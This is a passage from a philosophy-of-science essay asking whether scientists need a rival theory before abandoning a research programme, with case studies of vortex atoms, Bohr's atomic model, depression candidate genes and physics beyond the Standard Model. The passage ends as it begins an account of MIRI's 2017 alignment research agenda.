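Tait, Kelvin and Thomson gave up vortex atoms between four and ten years before the Cambridge physicist Joseph Larmor introduced electrons into his theory of the ether in 1894. The electron, which a defender of the replacement claim is likely to cite first, therefore cannot explain why they left. Thomson's experiments followed in 1897, and the new electrical physics made vortex atoms obsolete, which is a fair explanation of why the theory did not come back. Larmor himself had tried vortex atoms first, and turned to electrons after running into trouble with magnetism.

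The defender has a better reply, which is that a rival already existed in ordinary hard atoms. They were a real rival in explaining gases, since Thomson had offered his theory as an alternative to the standard one, in which small solid particles collide, and hardly anyone adopted Thomson's. But Kelvin did not go back to hard atoms. He had complained in 1867 that they explain nothing, because the physicist gives the atom whatever properties matter turns out to have. They offered no account of what an atom is that could compare with his. He had also proposed a model made of shells and springs in 1884, but he never meant it literally.

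If a broad outlook counts as a rival, the claim that abandonment requires a rival becomes impossible to refute, because some broad outlook is always available. Kragh's *A Sense of Crisis* (2012) describes how physicists increasingly attacked mechanics from about 1890 and tried to rebuild physics on energy, the ether or the electromagnetic field. In 1890 these ambitions did not include an account of the atom comparable to the vortex ring.

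The defender may also say that British physicists gave up only a hypothesis and kept the surrounding framework of mechanics and the ether. This is partly right, since Thomson reused his vortex calculations when he worked out how electrons might be arranged in an atom. But the vortex theory had its own core, its own plan of work and thirty years of papers, which is as much as Lakatos required of a programme. The reply is fair only if the defender says beforehand how large a framework must be to count as a programme. Every programme belongs to something larger that outlives it, so a defender who appeals to the larger framework each time a programme fails will never have to accept a counterexample.

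Vortex atoms are therefore a good but small exception to the rule that scientists abandon a programme only when they have a rival to it. The people who knew the theory best gave it up and then had no better account of the atom's structure for several years.

### Bohr's atom in 1924 and 1925

Bohr's programme was much bigger and ended much faster. Its core idea was that an electron circles the nucleus in one of a few permitted orbits, obeys ordinary mechanics while it stays there, and gives off light only when it jumps from one orbit to another. After 1913 this explained the spectrum of hydrogen and a good deal else, but by the early 1920s physicists were adding repairs that the theory gave them no reason to expect.

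Lakatos's first example is the light from molecules made of two atoms, which spin like dumb-bells. The theory gave them energies proportional to m², where m is a whole number. When a molecule drops from level m + 1 to level m, the frequency of its light should be

ν = (h/8π²I)[(m + 1)² − m²] = (h/8π²I)(2m + 1),

where h is Planck's constant and I measures how hard the molecule is to turn. The lines should therefore lie at 1, 3, 5 and so on times the basic frequency h/8π²I. They did not, so physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1):

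ν = (h/8π²I)[(m + 1)(m + 2) − m(m + 1)] = (h/8π²I)(2m + 2).

Now the lines lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with the same spacing as before but shifted by half a step. The new formula matched the observations, but nobody could say why the energy should contain m(m + 1) until quantum mechanics explained it.

Lakatos's other examples concern unexplained double lines in the spectra of metals such as sodium. In 1924 the German physicist Alfred Landé accounted for them with a special rule. In 1925 two young Dutch physicists, George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, proposed that the electron spins, although its surface would have had to move faster than light. Lakatos counted both proposals as signs that the programme was degenerating. The spin proposal is weak evidence of why anyone left the programme, since it came out in the autumn, after Werner Heisenberg's paper had begun the new quantum mechanics.

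In 1924 Bohr published a theory of light with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater. Arthur Compton had shown that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would, but Bohr did not want to accept particles of light. The three supposed instead that light waves only set the chance that an atom or electron will change its state. Energy would then be conserved on average over many events, but not in each one.

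Physicists could test this. When an X-ray scatters off an electron, the electron recoils. If energy balances only on average, the recoiling electron need not appear at the same moment as the scattered X-ray. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger in Berlin set up a counter for each, and by April 1925 they had found that the two arrived together far more often than they would by chance. Compton and Alfred Simon photographed the tracks in a cloud chamber and found that the angles also matched in individual events. Bohr wrote that all they could do now was give the theory an honourable funeral.

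The Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory is a poor counterexample, even though its inventors dropped it quickly. It was a single theory that lasted little more than a year, and it had an obvious rival in the light particles Albert Einstein had proposed in 1905. The Berlin experiment decided between the two but left Bohr's model of electron orbits intact.

Wolfgang Pauli's letters are better evidence about the orbits. In December 1924 he told Bohr that belief in definite electron orbits was a prejudice physicists ought to give up. On 21 May 1925 he wrote to a younger colleague, Ralph Kronig, that physics was terribly confused again, that he would rather have been a film comedian, and that he hoped Bohr would rescue everyone with a new idea. Heisenberg finished his paper in July. He dropped the orbits and calculated only with observable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of spectral lines.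 On 9 October Pauli told Kronig that Heisenberg's mechanics had given him "hope and joy in life" again, although it had not yet solved the riddle.

Pauli had thus rejected part of the programme's core at least seven months before Heisenberg offered anything in its place. He kept working, however, and early in 1925 he published the exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can have the same four quantum numbers. Those numbers came from the old theory. Pauli was unusually impatient, but he was not alone in his doubts. Max Born had already used the term "quantum mechanics" in the title of a 1924 paper, although no such theory existed yet.

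Was there a rival in print when Pauli wrote to Kronig in May? Louis de Broglie had published his main idea in 1923 and defended his thesis in November 1924. He proposed that an electron with momentum p has a wave of length λ = h/p. If the wave is to fit round an orbit of radius r without interfering with itself, a whole number n of wavelengths must fill the circle:

2πr = nλ = nh/p, so pr = nh/2π.

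This is the rule Bohr had simply assumed to pick out the permitted orbits. De Broglie also predicted that a beam of electrons would spread and interfere as light does.

Lakatos treated de Broglie's idea as the first version of the rival programme, wave mechanics. It had not yet defeated Bohr's programme by Lakatos's own three conditions. It predicted something new, but it explained only a small part of what Bohr's programme had explained, and Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer did not confirm electron interference until 1927. De Broglie had also kept the orbits and run his waves round them, so in 1924 his idea looked more like an explanation of Bohr's rule than a replacement for it. It does meet the looser definition of a rival, since it dealt with the same problem and people could compare it with Bohr's theory. But Pauli and Heisenberg did not give up orbits because of de Broglie, so the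 existence of his idea does little to explain why they left Bohr's programme.

The defender's best reply is that physicists kept using Bohr's theory until they had another one. This is true of the field as a whole. The only exception is that a few people had stopped believing in the theory some months before there was a replacement. Pauli was hoping for a new idea from Bohr, but that hope can't fairly be counted as a rival theory. Almost everyone who loses faith in a theory hopes for a better one, so counting hope as a rival would make it impossible to abandon a theory without one.

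The case raises a difficulty for Lakatos's account of what the successor must be like. Heisenberg's paper dealt only with very simple systems. Bohr had explained the hydrogen spectrum in 1913, but Pauli did not derive it from the new mechanics until January 1926. Physicists such as Born and Pauli had switched to the new theory before it could match the old one's best-known success.

### Candidate genes for depression

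The third programme, the search for genes that affect depression, involved far more people than the work on vortex atoms. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the differences between people in their liability to depression. In the 1990s researchers could not cheaply read the whole genome, so they picked a few genes that seemed likely to matter, given what they believed about the biology of the illness. Their favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein on which many antidepressants act. One stretch of this gene comes in a short and a long version, which made it easy to study.

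Early studies linked the serotonin transporter gene to depression, but other researchers could not replicate the results. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that the short version of the gene raises the risk mainly in people who have been through stressful events. Others suggested that the field had the right genes but was studying the wrong variants. In Lakatos's terms, both moves were changes to the protective belt. The core was the assumption that a few genes that researchers could identify on biological grounds have effects large enough to detect in a few hundred people.

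Testing genes for a link to depression was a research programme, and each gene was one hypothesis within it. A 2014 review, *The Genetics of Major Depression*, found more than 1,500 articles in a search on genetic association and depression, and reported that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. It listed pooled analyses for 26 of them, and the results were statistically significant for seven.

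In 2019 Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested the programme as a whole. They searched articles from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of these genes, most of the research had focused on one variant. They publicly registered their analysis plan before they began, so that they could not choose a method to suit the results.

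The data came from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, and from an international consortium that had compared 120,201 people with a history of depression with 323,063 people without one. The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, whereas the median sample was 345 in an earlier review of studies that combined genes with life events.

Border and colleagues measured depression in eight ways, including its severity and how often it came back. They ran about 640 tests of whether each of the 16 variants affected depression by itself, and whether it did so in people who had suffered trauma or hardship. They counted a result as significant if the probability of getting it by chance was below 0.05/16, or about 0.003, so chance alone should have produced about two significant results. They found one, for a variant that changed the severity of current symptoms by less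 than 2% per copy.

None of the combinations of gene and environment passed the test. Childhood trauma itself raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the data could detect a real influence. The odds ratio for the combination of childhood trauma and the short serotonin gene was 0.988, where 1 means no effect. Taken together, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. One of them, a dopamine receptor gene, was linked to depression in the consortium's data but not in the Biobank's.

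Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression badly. Border and colleagues simulated such errors. Even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to find. This is the sort of argument Kline had in mind, in which researchers show that no plausible fault in the auxiliary assumptions can save the theory. They also compared the candidate genes with other genes, and Keller summed up the result in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019): "There's just nothing there." The comparison did not require another theory of depression.

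By then most geneticists had moved to genome-wide studies, which scan millions of variants without first guessing which ones matter. This method was not itself a rival to the candidate-gene programme, because someone who believed in candidate genes could have used it to look for them. Border and colleagues tested the candidate genes with data that others had gathered for genome-wide work.

But the method came with the theory that depression depends on very many variants, each with a tiny effect, which contradicts the core of the candidate-gene programme. The strongest variant that a genome-wide study had found by then raised the odds of depression by only 4.4% per copy. A study would need about 34,100 people to have a good chance of detecting it, roughly a hundred times the median sample in the earlier work. Border and colleagues also checked the 16 strongest results from the consortium's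 genome-wide study in the separate Biobank data. Three replicated, which was within the range of two to seven they would have expected.

The theory of many small effects can also explain the old programme's apparent success. Small studies of weak effects produce many false positives, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. In the review of studies that combined genes with life events, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to repeat them were. So by 2019 the old programme had a rival close to what Lakatos had demanded.

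Most geneticists, however, had moved to the rival method, genome-wide studies, before anyone had shown that it worked for depression. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, reported that genome-wide studies had quickly replaced candidate-gene studies, although they had not clearly identified any variants for depression either. A year later, *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* still described them as having failed to do so. Geneticists had good reasons to switch, since the method was working for other conditions, such as schizophrenia, and the idea that many small genetic effects add up was almost a century old.

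Not everyone abandoned the candidate-gene approach. Keller said that geneticists had known for years that it was flawed, while psychologists and others went on publishing. A few did so even after 2019. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* (2021) found no link between any of the six genes and the disorder in patients in north-western Pakistan, and recommended studying the same genes in more detail. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) used the candidate-gene approach but concluded that its results supported the move away from it. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, still collected candidate-gene findings but warned that large effects from a single common variant are unlikely.

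Kuhn's defenders can fairly say that the theory of many small effects was the successor. That is right for researchers who left after the genome-wide studies of depression began to succeed, but only partly right for those who left earlier. Kuhn's defenders can also say that he restricted his advice to mature sciences, and psychiatric genetics in 2000 would not have qualified. This is not an excuse, because Kuhn set out that condition long before anyone could apply it to this case.

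Two other replies would protect the claim from any evidence. One is that the new method was itself the rival. Researchers who keep studying a problem always use some method, so they would never be without a rival. The other is that "these genes do nothing special" was a rival theory. Every theory has a denial. If a denial counted as a rival, the seabird laboratory could abandon smell for the theory that smell isn't the explanation, and any field could drop any theory and still satisfy the rule.

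### When the questions change

The philosopher K. Brad Wray offers a different explanation of why scientists discard theories. He argues that every theory leaves things out, and that what its inventors leave out depends on the questions they want to answer. As scientists answer those questions they move on to others, and sooner or later they come to one that the theory was never meant for, where an omission that used to be harmless gets in their way. They may then discard the theory because it no longer serves their interests, without having found it false.

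For a long time astronomers ignored the planets' masses, because they only wanted to predict their positions. When Newton wanted one theory for falling stones and moving planets, he had to include their masses. Questions can also appear suddenly. People used to think the planets were fixed in spheres of ether, so nobody had to ask what kept them in their orbits. Then, in the 1570s and 1580s, astronomers observed comets that seemed to pass straight through the spheres, and that question needed an answer.

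This is consistent with the replacement claim. Wray writes that scientists will generally want an alternative before they discard a theory, since they cannot do most research without a theory. He is explaining why they become dissatisfied with a theory, and in most of his examples a new one followed.

Johannes Kepler wanted to know why there were exactly six planets, and in 1596 he answered that the five regular solids fit into the gaps between six spheres. Nobody has given a better reason why there should be six. Kepler's answer has no successor because astronomers found more planets and stopped expecting a theory to explain their number. It was largely one man's hypothesis, so it is not a counterexample to Kuhn, but a whole programme could end in the same way.

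Part of the vortex theory survived in mathematics. Tait had begun to classify knots because he thought atoms might be knotted rings, but by 1884 he was publishing on knots without mentioning atoms, and mathematicians still study knot theory. J. J. Thomson became absorbed in how electricity passes through gases. Wray notes that scientists need colleagues who care about the same questions, and that those who stray too far lose their audience. That fits the case of Hicks. In 1898 he described families of spiral vortices whose properties recurred in a pattern, much like those of the chemical elements, but chemists ignored him.

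Changed interests explain some of the departures from vortex atoms but very little of the other two cases. Kelvin, however, gave failures as his reasons for leaving and said that the subject had never stopped interesting him. Geneticists who gave up candidate genes were still looking for the genetic causes of depression, and Heisenberg was still trying to explain spectra. Even when people do lose interest in a theory, it is often because the theory is failing, and then the failure is the real reason they leave.

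A defender of the claim that rejecting a programme requires a successor might use Wray's argument to say that scientists who leave without one have changed the subject rather than rejected anything. That is fair for Tait, but Kelvin kept the question and gave up his answer. If every departure counts as a change of interest, no evidence can count against the claim. Even where the reply is fair, it limits the claim to fields whose members still want their question answered, so no one can use the claim to decide whether a field should go on asking its question.

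The table gives the answers for the time when the leading researchers turned away from each programme.

| Question | Vortex atoms, about 1884–1890 | Bohr's atom, 1924–1925 | Candidate genes, about 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme or hypothesis? | A small programme | A large programme | A large programme made up of many small hypotheses |
| Stopped working or believing? | Kelvin stopped both; J. J. Thomson stopped working on it but kept hoping | Some stopped believing; nearly all kept working until the new mechanics | Most geneticists stopped both; some other researchers carried on |
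| Rival at that date? | For gases, yes; for what an atom is, no | De Broglie's, in outline; Heisenberg's from July 1925 | At first a general theory with no results for depression; a confirmed one by 2019 |
| What happened to the problem? | Some kept it; others moved to new questions | Kept | Kept |

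## Deciding what to work on when there is no rival, 1977 to 2026

When J. J. Thomson stopped working on vortex atoms, he had no better theory of the atom, but he did have other work to do, studying how electricity passes through gases. People who give up a theory can nearly always find something else to work on, even if they have no other theory of the same subject to believe.

Laudan's 1977 distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is very important to the replacement claim. He thought that accepting a theory meant choosing it from a group of competing theories and treating it as true. If he was right, a field with only one theory has nothing to choose from. But a scientist can pursue two contradictory traditions by turns, as Fischer explains. She can start on something new before deciding whether the old theory is false, and she can stop working on the old theory without ever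 deciding.

So even if we need a rival before we stop believing in a programme, it doesn't follow that we need one before we stop working on it. Lakatos had treated these as the same decision when he defined rejecting a programme as ceasing to work on it. After Laudan, anyone who tells the seabird laboratory to go on studying smell has to show that this is a better use of its time than the alternatives. Laudan's own test can't show this, because he recommended the tradition that has recently solved problems faster than its rivals, and the smell programme has no rivals.

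Reasons for working on a theory also differ from evidence that it is true. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, mentions that a theory may be worth working on because it is testable, comes with a useful analogy, or suggests new experiments. A programme can lose these attractions without its core becoming less probable. Fischer reports an example from the philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with a heavy nucleus in place of the sun, and physicists could tell from the comparison which quantities to investigate. Whitt thought that an analogy holds promise only while part of the likeness is still unexplored. Once physicists have worked through it, they have one less reason to continue, even if no one has thought of a better analogy. Analogies therefore seem to have a saturation point, although Lakatos denied that programmes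 do.

### Better than what?

If we make a comparative judgement of pursuitworthiness and rank only theories of how the seabirds navigate, the smell theory comes first however badly it is doing, because it is the only one. To condemn a programme with no competitor in the ranking, we need an absolute judgement that its likely results do not justify the effort.

Fischer writes the pursuitworthiness of a research project R as

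PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R).

Here C is the cost, and EEG is the expected epistemic gain, which is what we would learn from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. One project is better than another if its PW is higher. On the most natural reading, a project is worth pursuing only if its PW is above zero.

Fischer warns that researchers usually cannot calculate these scores, because they would need to know every possible outcome and its probability, and to measure knowledge in the same unit as cost, such as dollars. He thinks the formula still settles some comparisons. If two projects have the same expected gain, the cheaper one is better, and if they cost the same, the one with the larger expected gain is better. Neither comparison requires a common unit for gain and cost. Judging a programme without a rival is harder, because it requires an absolute judgement that weighs the programme's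 gain against its own cost, which needs at least a rough common unit.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, consider the suggestion that anyone who calls an idea worth pursuing is implicitly comparing it with an alternative, such as eating ice cream. They answer that an idea with drawbacks and no gains at all is not worth pursuing, whatever the alternatives. That is true, but few real programmes are so hopeless. The seabird laboratory, for example, learns a little from every failed experiment.

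When a programme still teaches its researchers something, much of the loss from continuing it is what they could have learned from other work. Duerr and Fischer count this as a loss too. Deciding whether to continue therefore still requires a comparison, but both the laboratory and the foundation that pays for it can compare the programme with projects on any subject. The chance that the staff could find out why the chicks are dying may be enough reason to abandon the programme.

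### Weighing what an idea promises

Duerr and Fischer call their proposal the virtue-economic account. It starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's observation that people can think of far more hypotheses than they have the time, energy and money to test. They argue that any theory of pursuitworthiness should explain what counts as a benefit or a cost, who weighs them against each other, and how.

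The benefits Duerr and Fischer consider are the qualities that scientists want in a finished theory. It should fit the evidence, explain a lot, connect phenomena that seemed unrelated, agree with the rest of what we know, and lead to further discoveries. A theory must already have such qualities for scientists to accept it, but a reasonable prospect of them may be enough for scientists to work on it. Duerr and Fischer also count by-products, such as a better measurement technique, which can be useful even if the idea fails.

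In their account, an idea takes less mental effort to develop if it is simple, fits established science, resembles something researchers already understand, or comes with a clear plan for further work. Without such a plan, researchers have to start from scratch at each step.

This gives Lakatos's idea of degeneration a practical consequence that he did not draw in 1970. As a programme's plan runs out, each new version takes more invention than the last, and as its predictions fail, researchers should expect to learn less from it. Both happen whether or not a rival exists.

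An idealised scientist does the weighing, someone who knows the relevant science and cares only about its aims. A real judge's opinion counts for more the closer the judge comes to this ideal. Duerr and Fischer give no formula for the weighing. Judges rank the qualities they value, check the ranking against past theories they admire, such as Bohr's model of the atom, and against their general views about science, then adjust all three until they fit together. Two competent judges may still rationally disagree.

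Someone who checks the weights mainly against admired theories learns what promising ideas looked like when they worked, but not how often equally attractive ideas failed. The vortex theory of atoms would have scored very well in 1870. It was simple, tied chemistry to mechanics, and gave mathematicians decades of work. A judge who had included it among her examples when setting the weights might have given less credit for elegance and more for early contact with experiment.

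Duerr and Fischer also deliberately leave money out of their account, and say that a more realistic version would have to add the aims and resources of particular people. For the foundation that pays for the smell research, the expense is a large part of the decision. The account allows rational disagreement, so a foundation can use it to explain why it is ending a grant, but not to prove to the director that she was wrong to ask for a renewal.

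One part of their argument is easier to apply. Some projects can teach us something important whatever the result. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists expected this of the search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by their main theory. Finding it would confirm the prediction, and excluding it would show that something was badly wrong. The seabird laboratory could also learn a good deal from either result the first time it blocked its birds' nostrils. After the tenth failure, another would teach it almost nothing, so repeating the experiment is worthwhile only if success is still reasonably likely.

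### How far ahead can anyone judge?

All of this assumes that someone can judge what a project is likely to achieve. Jamie Shaw, a philosopher of science, doubts that anyone can do this for much of science. Fischer reports that Shaw defends an "equivalence principle", under which we can treat all research proposals as equally likely to lead to success. Shaw limits the principle to what he calls luxury science, which has no deadline set by a practical or moral need. One of his examples is research to test Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes should give off. He says that choosing between such projects is a matter of taste. In urgent science, such as work on a vaccine during a pandemic, he thinks people can judge to some extent how promising a project is.

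*Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction* (Shaw 2022) surveys studies that compare reviewers' scores for papers and grant proposals with how the work later did, often measured by citations. Shaw found that the scores predict success to some degree for about five years and hardly at all after that, though he calls his survey rough. He also gives a reason to expect this result. Engineers can sensibly estimate whether a battery for passenger planes is possible within five years, because the materials, safety rules and market will not change much in that time. Twenty years earlier, the same question would have been mostly guesswork.

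If he is right, no one can condemn or defend a luxury programme by pointing to its long-term prospects. A foundation that ended the smell research would be no more or less reasonable than one that paid for another thirty years of it.

Even over short periods, the evidence on how well reviewers predict a project's output is mixed. Li and Agha tested whether review scores for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) predict later output after allowing for what applicants had already accomplished (*Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated version of their paper). Among funded projects from similar applicants, those with better scores tended to produce more papers, patents and citations, a result that Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes as noisy but real. Grens, in *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success*, reports that another study of NIH grants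 reached the opposite conclusion, since many projects with relatively poor scores were very productive.

Both studies covered only projects that had won funding, so they can't show how the rejected ones would have done. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a programme should end. Journals published many papers on candidate genes for depression for years, and a reviewer who favoured that research in 2003 would probably have looked like a good forecaster if judged by citations. Ranking also only compares proposals with each other, so reviewers could rank every proposal correctly and still be unable to say whether the best one was worth its cost.

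Fischer replies to Shaw that luxury science has deadlines too, and that they come from inside science. If a project will produce nothing for decades, few researchers will make a career of it. Once too few are left, the project ends and its results are lost rather than delayed. Particle physicists similarly worry that if no new machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, young experimenters will have nothing to train on, and the field may lose skills it needs for later discoveries. Fischer concludes that people need criteria for choosing basic research as well.

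He is right that delay can do harm, but needing criteria doesn't produce them. Shaw's evidence is about how far ahead reviewers can see, and a deadline doesn't help a physicist see further. Fischer accepts that success is harder to predict in basic research, which he attributes to the lack of a well-defined need that would let researchers plan a project in steps and check each one. That seems a better explanation than Shaw's, but it leaves much the same uncertainty.

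Shaw sets three conditions for research to count as urgent. The research must be feasible, with the staff, equipment and permissions in place. There must be a moral case for having the result soon. And researchers must be able to predict that they can get the result in time. In his example, an American president demands a bomb that harms only foreign spies and wants it by next Saturday. The president needs the knowledge urgently, but funders should ignore the request because nobody can meet it.

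The requirement to predict success excludes very important problems that people need to solve by a certain date but have no idea whether they can. Shaw's urgent science does not include such problems, but they are not luxuries either. Time pressure alone does not make people choose well. Stojanovic (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in urgent research*, argues that research on urgent sustainability problems is full of dubious methods and aims.

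### Stagnant programmes

The stagnant programmes that Branahl wants to protect may look unpromising only because nobody can test them yet. He gives four criteria for them:

1. The programme has gone so long without a confirmed prediction that its own researchers no longer consider it progressive.
2. No rival is doing better. Branahl relaxes this a little, so that two programmes can both be stagnant if the same obstacle stops them both.
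3. The obstacle is outside the researchers' control. Wrong predictions, bad methods and questions that never made sense do not count.
4. The work is too important to give up. Signs of this include public support, continued funding and plenty of young researchers.

Branahl sets no time limit for the first criterion, because someone could always ask why not wait longer. "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins," he writes. He leaves each discipline to decide when the wait has become too long.

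Branahl's main example is the search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the theory that describes all known fundamental particles and every force except gravity. Since the 1970s physicists have proposed at least a hundred extensions, and experiments have confirmed none. Present colliders reach energies of roughly 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), but some of the proposed particles would appear only near 10¹⁵ GeV, about a hundred billion times higher. A planned successor to the Large Hadron Collider might reach 10⁵ GeV in some forty years, and on a very generous estimate a newer technology could reach 10⁷ GeV. Branahl suggests that the correct theory may already be in print, with nobody able to check it for centuries.

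The other example is quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum theory. String theory and loop quantum gravity are two approaches to it, and neither has any experimental support. Fischer notes that probing the relevant energies with current technology would require a collider about a tenth as large as the distance from the earth to the sun.

Branahl argues for patience with stagnant programmes because they have no relevant results to judge them by, whereas degenerating programmes have a bad record. People who treat the two alike may discard a correct theory because they lack a large enough machine to test it. He thinks researchers can continue a stagnant programme without guilt, or at least pause it without disgrace.

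The distinction is useful, but the criteria may also protect programmes that should end. Many particle physicists expected to find new particles soon after the Higgs boson. Its mass seemed to require a very fine adjustment of the Standard Model's parameters, and they thought a theory without such an adjustment would predict new particles at energies not much higher. Physicists call this the naturalness argument. According to Fischer, more than a decade without such a discovery has cast doubt on it. Branahl includes the principle of naturalness in the programme's hard core.

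Branahl acknowledges that some branches are degenerating, that the programme may need to get rid of its weak parts before anyone calls it stagnant, and that his case rests on particles far out of reach. But a failing programme could still come to count as stagnant. Its supporters could predict a particle within reach of their collider, fail to find it, and decide that it must be too heavy for any machine they can build. They could then blame the machine. The criteria would be harder to abuse if they also required the obstacle to have existed when researchers first made the prediction.

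Funding and young researchers, which the fourth criterion treats as signs of importance, are also weak evidence of it. They show that a programme is popular, and research on candidate genes for depression was popular too. The second criterion has a similar fault. A programme may have no rival because everyone in the field has been working on the same idea, and the criterion would then count that dominance as a reason to be patient with the programme.

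Vortex atoms are a good test of the criteria, because supporters could have used them to defend staying with the programme, yet Kelvin and Thomson did better to leave. In 1885 nobody had a better account of what an atom is, and the question was clearly important. Branahl also counts limits of the human intellect as obstacles, so supporters could have pointed to the difficulty of the mathematics and said that their programme was stagnant rather than failing. A determined supporter could even have dismissed Reynolds's objection about the speed of sound by saying that the mathematics was still too crude to settle it.

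There is a further gap between Branahl's diagnosis and his advice. He says that nobody can currently judge a stagnant programme, favourably or unfavourably. This is a reason not to call the programme a failure, but it hardly justifies spending more on it. If researchers are waiting for a machine, extra work before it arrives may achieve very little. Branahl seems to recognise this in a footnote about the proposed collider, which would cost some 20 billion dollars. He suggests there that funders might "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of progress. Waiting in this way is close to shelving the programme, because most of the effort goes elsewhere even though the programme keeps its good reputation.

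### An invented example with a deadline

The following example and its numbers are invented. In five years, an energy company will finalise the layout of a wind farm near the seabirds' island. Knowing how the birds navigate would let the company keep its turbines out of their way, but only if the laboratory finds this out before then.

The laboratory can continue to study smell, which has a 1% chance of success each year. Or it can stop and look for a better idea. The search takes two years and has a 30% chance of finding a new line of research, which would then have a 6% chance of success each year. With five years left, that leaves three years to work on the new line. The chances of an answer in time are:

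Continue: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Search: 0.3 × (1 − 0.94³) = 5.1%

Searching is slightly better. Now suppose that the company will fix its layout in three years. Searching leaves only one year to use whatever the laboratory finds:

Continue: 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

Search: 0.3 × 0.06 = 1.8%

Continuing to work on the smell theory is now the better choice, although the theory is no more likely to be true than before. Searching for a rival takes up most of the laboratory's time, which it cannot spare.

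Next, suppose that smell research can't succeed without a sensor fine enough to detect odours over the sea, and that building one will take eight years. Continuing then has no value for the wind farm, so the laboratory should search in both cases.

| Time left | Continue, if smell research could succeed now | Continue, if it needs eight more years | Search for a new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
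| Three years | 3.0% | 0% | 1.8% |

A deadline therefore favours a line of research that could succeed soon over a time-consuming search for an alternative, but it counts heavily against a line that cannot succeed before the date. Anyone who argues from a deadline, as MIRI later did, has to say how long each option would take.

The laboratory has no rival theory in any of these cases, only a 30% chance of finding one or the beginnings of one. That chance could not replace the smell theory under the replacement claim, but it can still be worth more than another five years of the same experiments.

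These figures are for a laboratory that gives up if the search fails. If it goes back to smell instead, searching gives a 7.2% chance with five years left and 2.5% with three, so the better choice is the same in each case. The original five-year result is very close. Continuing would be better if the chance of finding a new line were below about 29%, and nobody could estimate such a chance to within a percentage point. With the sensor eight years away, the laboratory needs to know only that smell research will not be ready in time and that the search has some chance.

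### Keeping a few people on the old line

So far the laboratory has put everyone on one option. Suppose instead that it has ten researchers and five years, that smell research could succeed now, and that two people stay on it while eight look for a new line. If results were proportional to effort, the two would have a 0.2% chance a year of succeeding, the eight would have a 24% chance of finding a new line, and the combined chance of an answer would be about 5.0%, almost the same as without the split.

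Research output is rarely so proportional to the number of people. The two who stay may be those who know the equipment best, and they can drop the least useful experiments. If they keep half of the old yearly chance, and the search has a 25% chance of finding something, the combined figure rises to about 6.6%, better than either option alone. The case for a small group therefore depends on how much of the old line's value a few people can preserve. They may preserve most of it if the theory needs only desks and computers, but not if the work needs a collider, which two people cannot run.

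A small group can also protect a field that has misjudged the new line. *What Should We Do in Science?*, a 2022 blog post, draws on the argument that scientific knowledge is more robust if alternatives are available when the best theory runs into problems. The post criticises the habit of continuing only with existing programmes, but the argument applies equally to a field that moves to a new idea all at once. If the new line fails after four years, somebody should still know how to run the old experiments.

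Duerr and Fischer describe a low period for general relativity from about 1925 to 1955, when research on the theory stagnated outside the mainstream of physics. It revived from the mid-1950s, with many more researchers and results. They use the case to show that a theory may progress slowly only because few people are working on it. The revival is an encouraging precedent, but much less so for the smell programme, because general relativity had already passed impressive tests before most physicists lost interest in it, and the smell programme has failed its tests.

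If the old line of research has to wait eight years for a sensor, even a small group may be too many people to keep on it. Two researchers with nothing to test would mainly be preserving a skill, and they could do some of that by writing down their methods, storing the recordings and occasionally checking whether anyone has built the sensor. They could spend the rest of their time on the search.

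## MIRI, 2017 to 2024: an alignment agenda dropped before another was found

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought they faced a real deadline, unlike the seabird laboratory's invented one. They wanted to work out how to build AI that is smarter than people and still does what its makers intend, before somebody built AI that smart without knowing how to make it do so. In 2017 they started a new line of research on this problem. Three years later MIRI's leaders gave it up as their main project, although they had nothing to replace it with.

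### New foundations, 2017

MIRI changed direction partly because its senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, sooner than they had before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. The staff did not agree on a date and still gave a medium-to-high probability to scenarios with no AGI by 2035. They planned to spend the year on some very preliminary ideas, keep those ideas private, and decide in the autumn how much more work to put into them.

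The ideas concerned an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way to train modern AI. In gradient descent, a computer measures a system's error on some examples, slightly changes the numbers inside the system to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained system may work very well, but nobody designed its inner workings, and it is hard to find out what it is aiming at. MIRI's researchers thought that an AGI made this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described their search for new foundations for optimization that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning about programs. The ideas came from MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nate Soares, who ran the institute.

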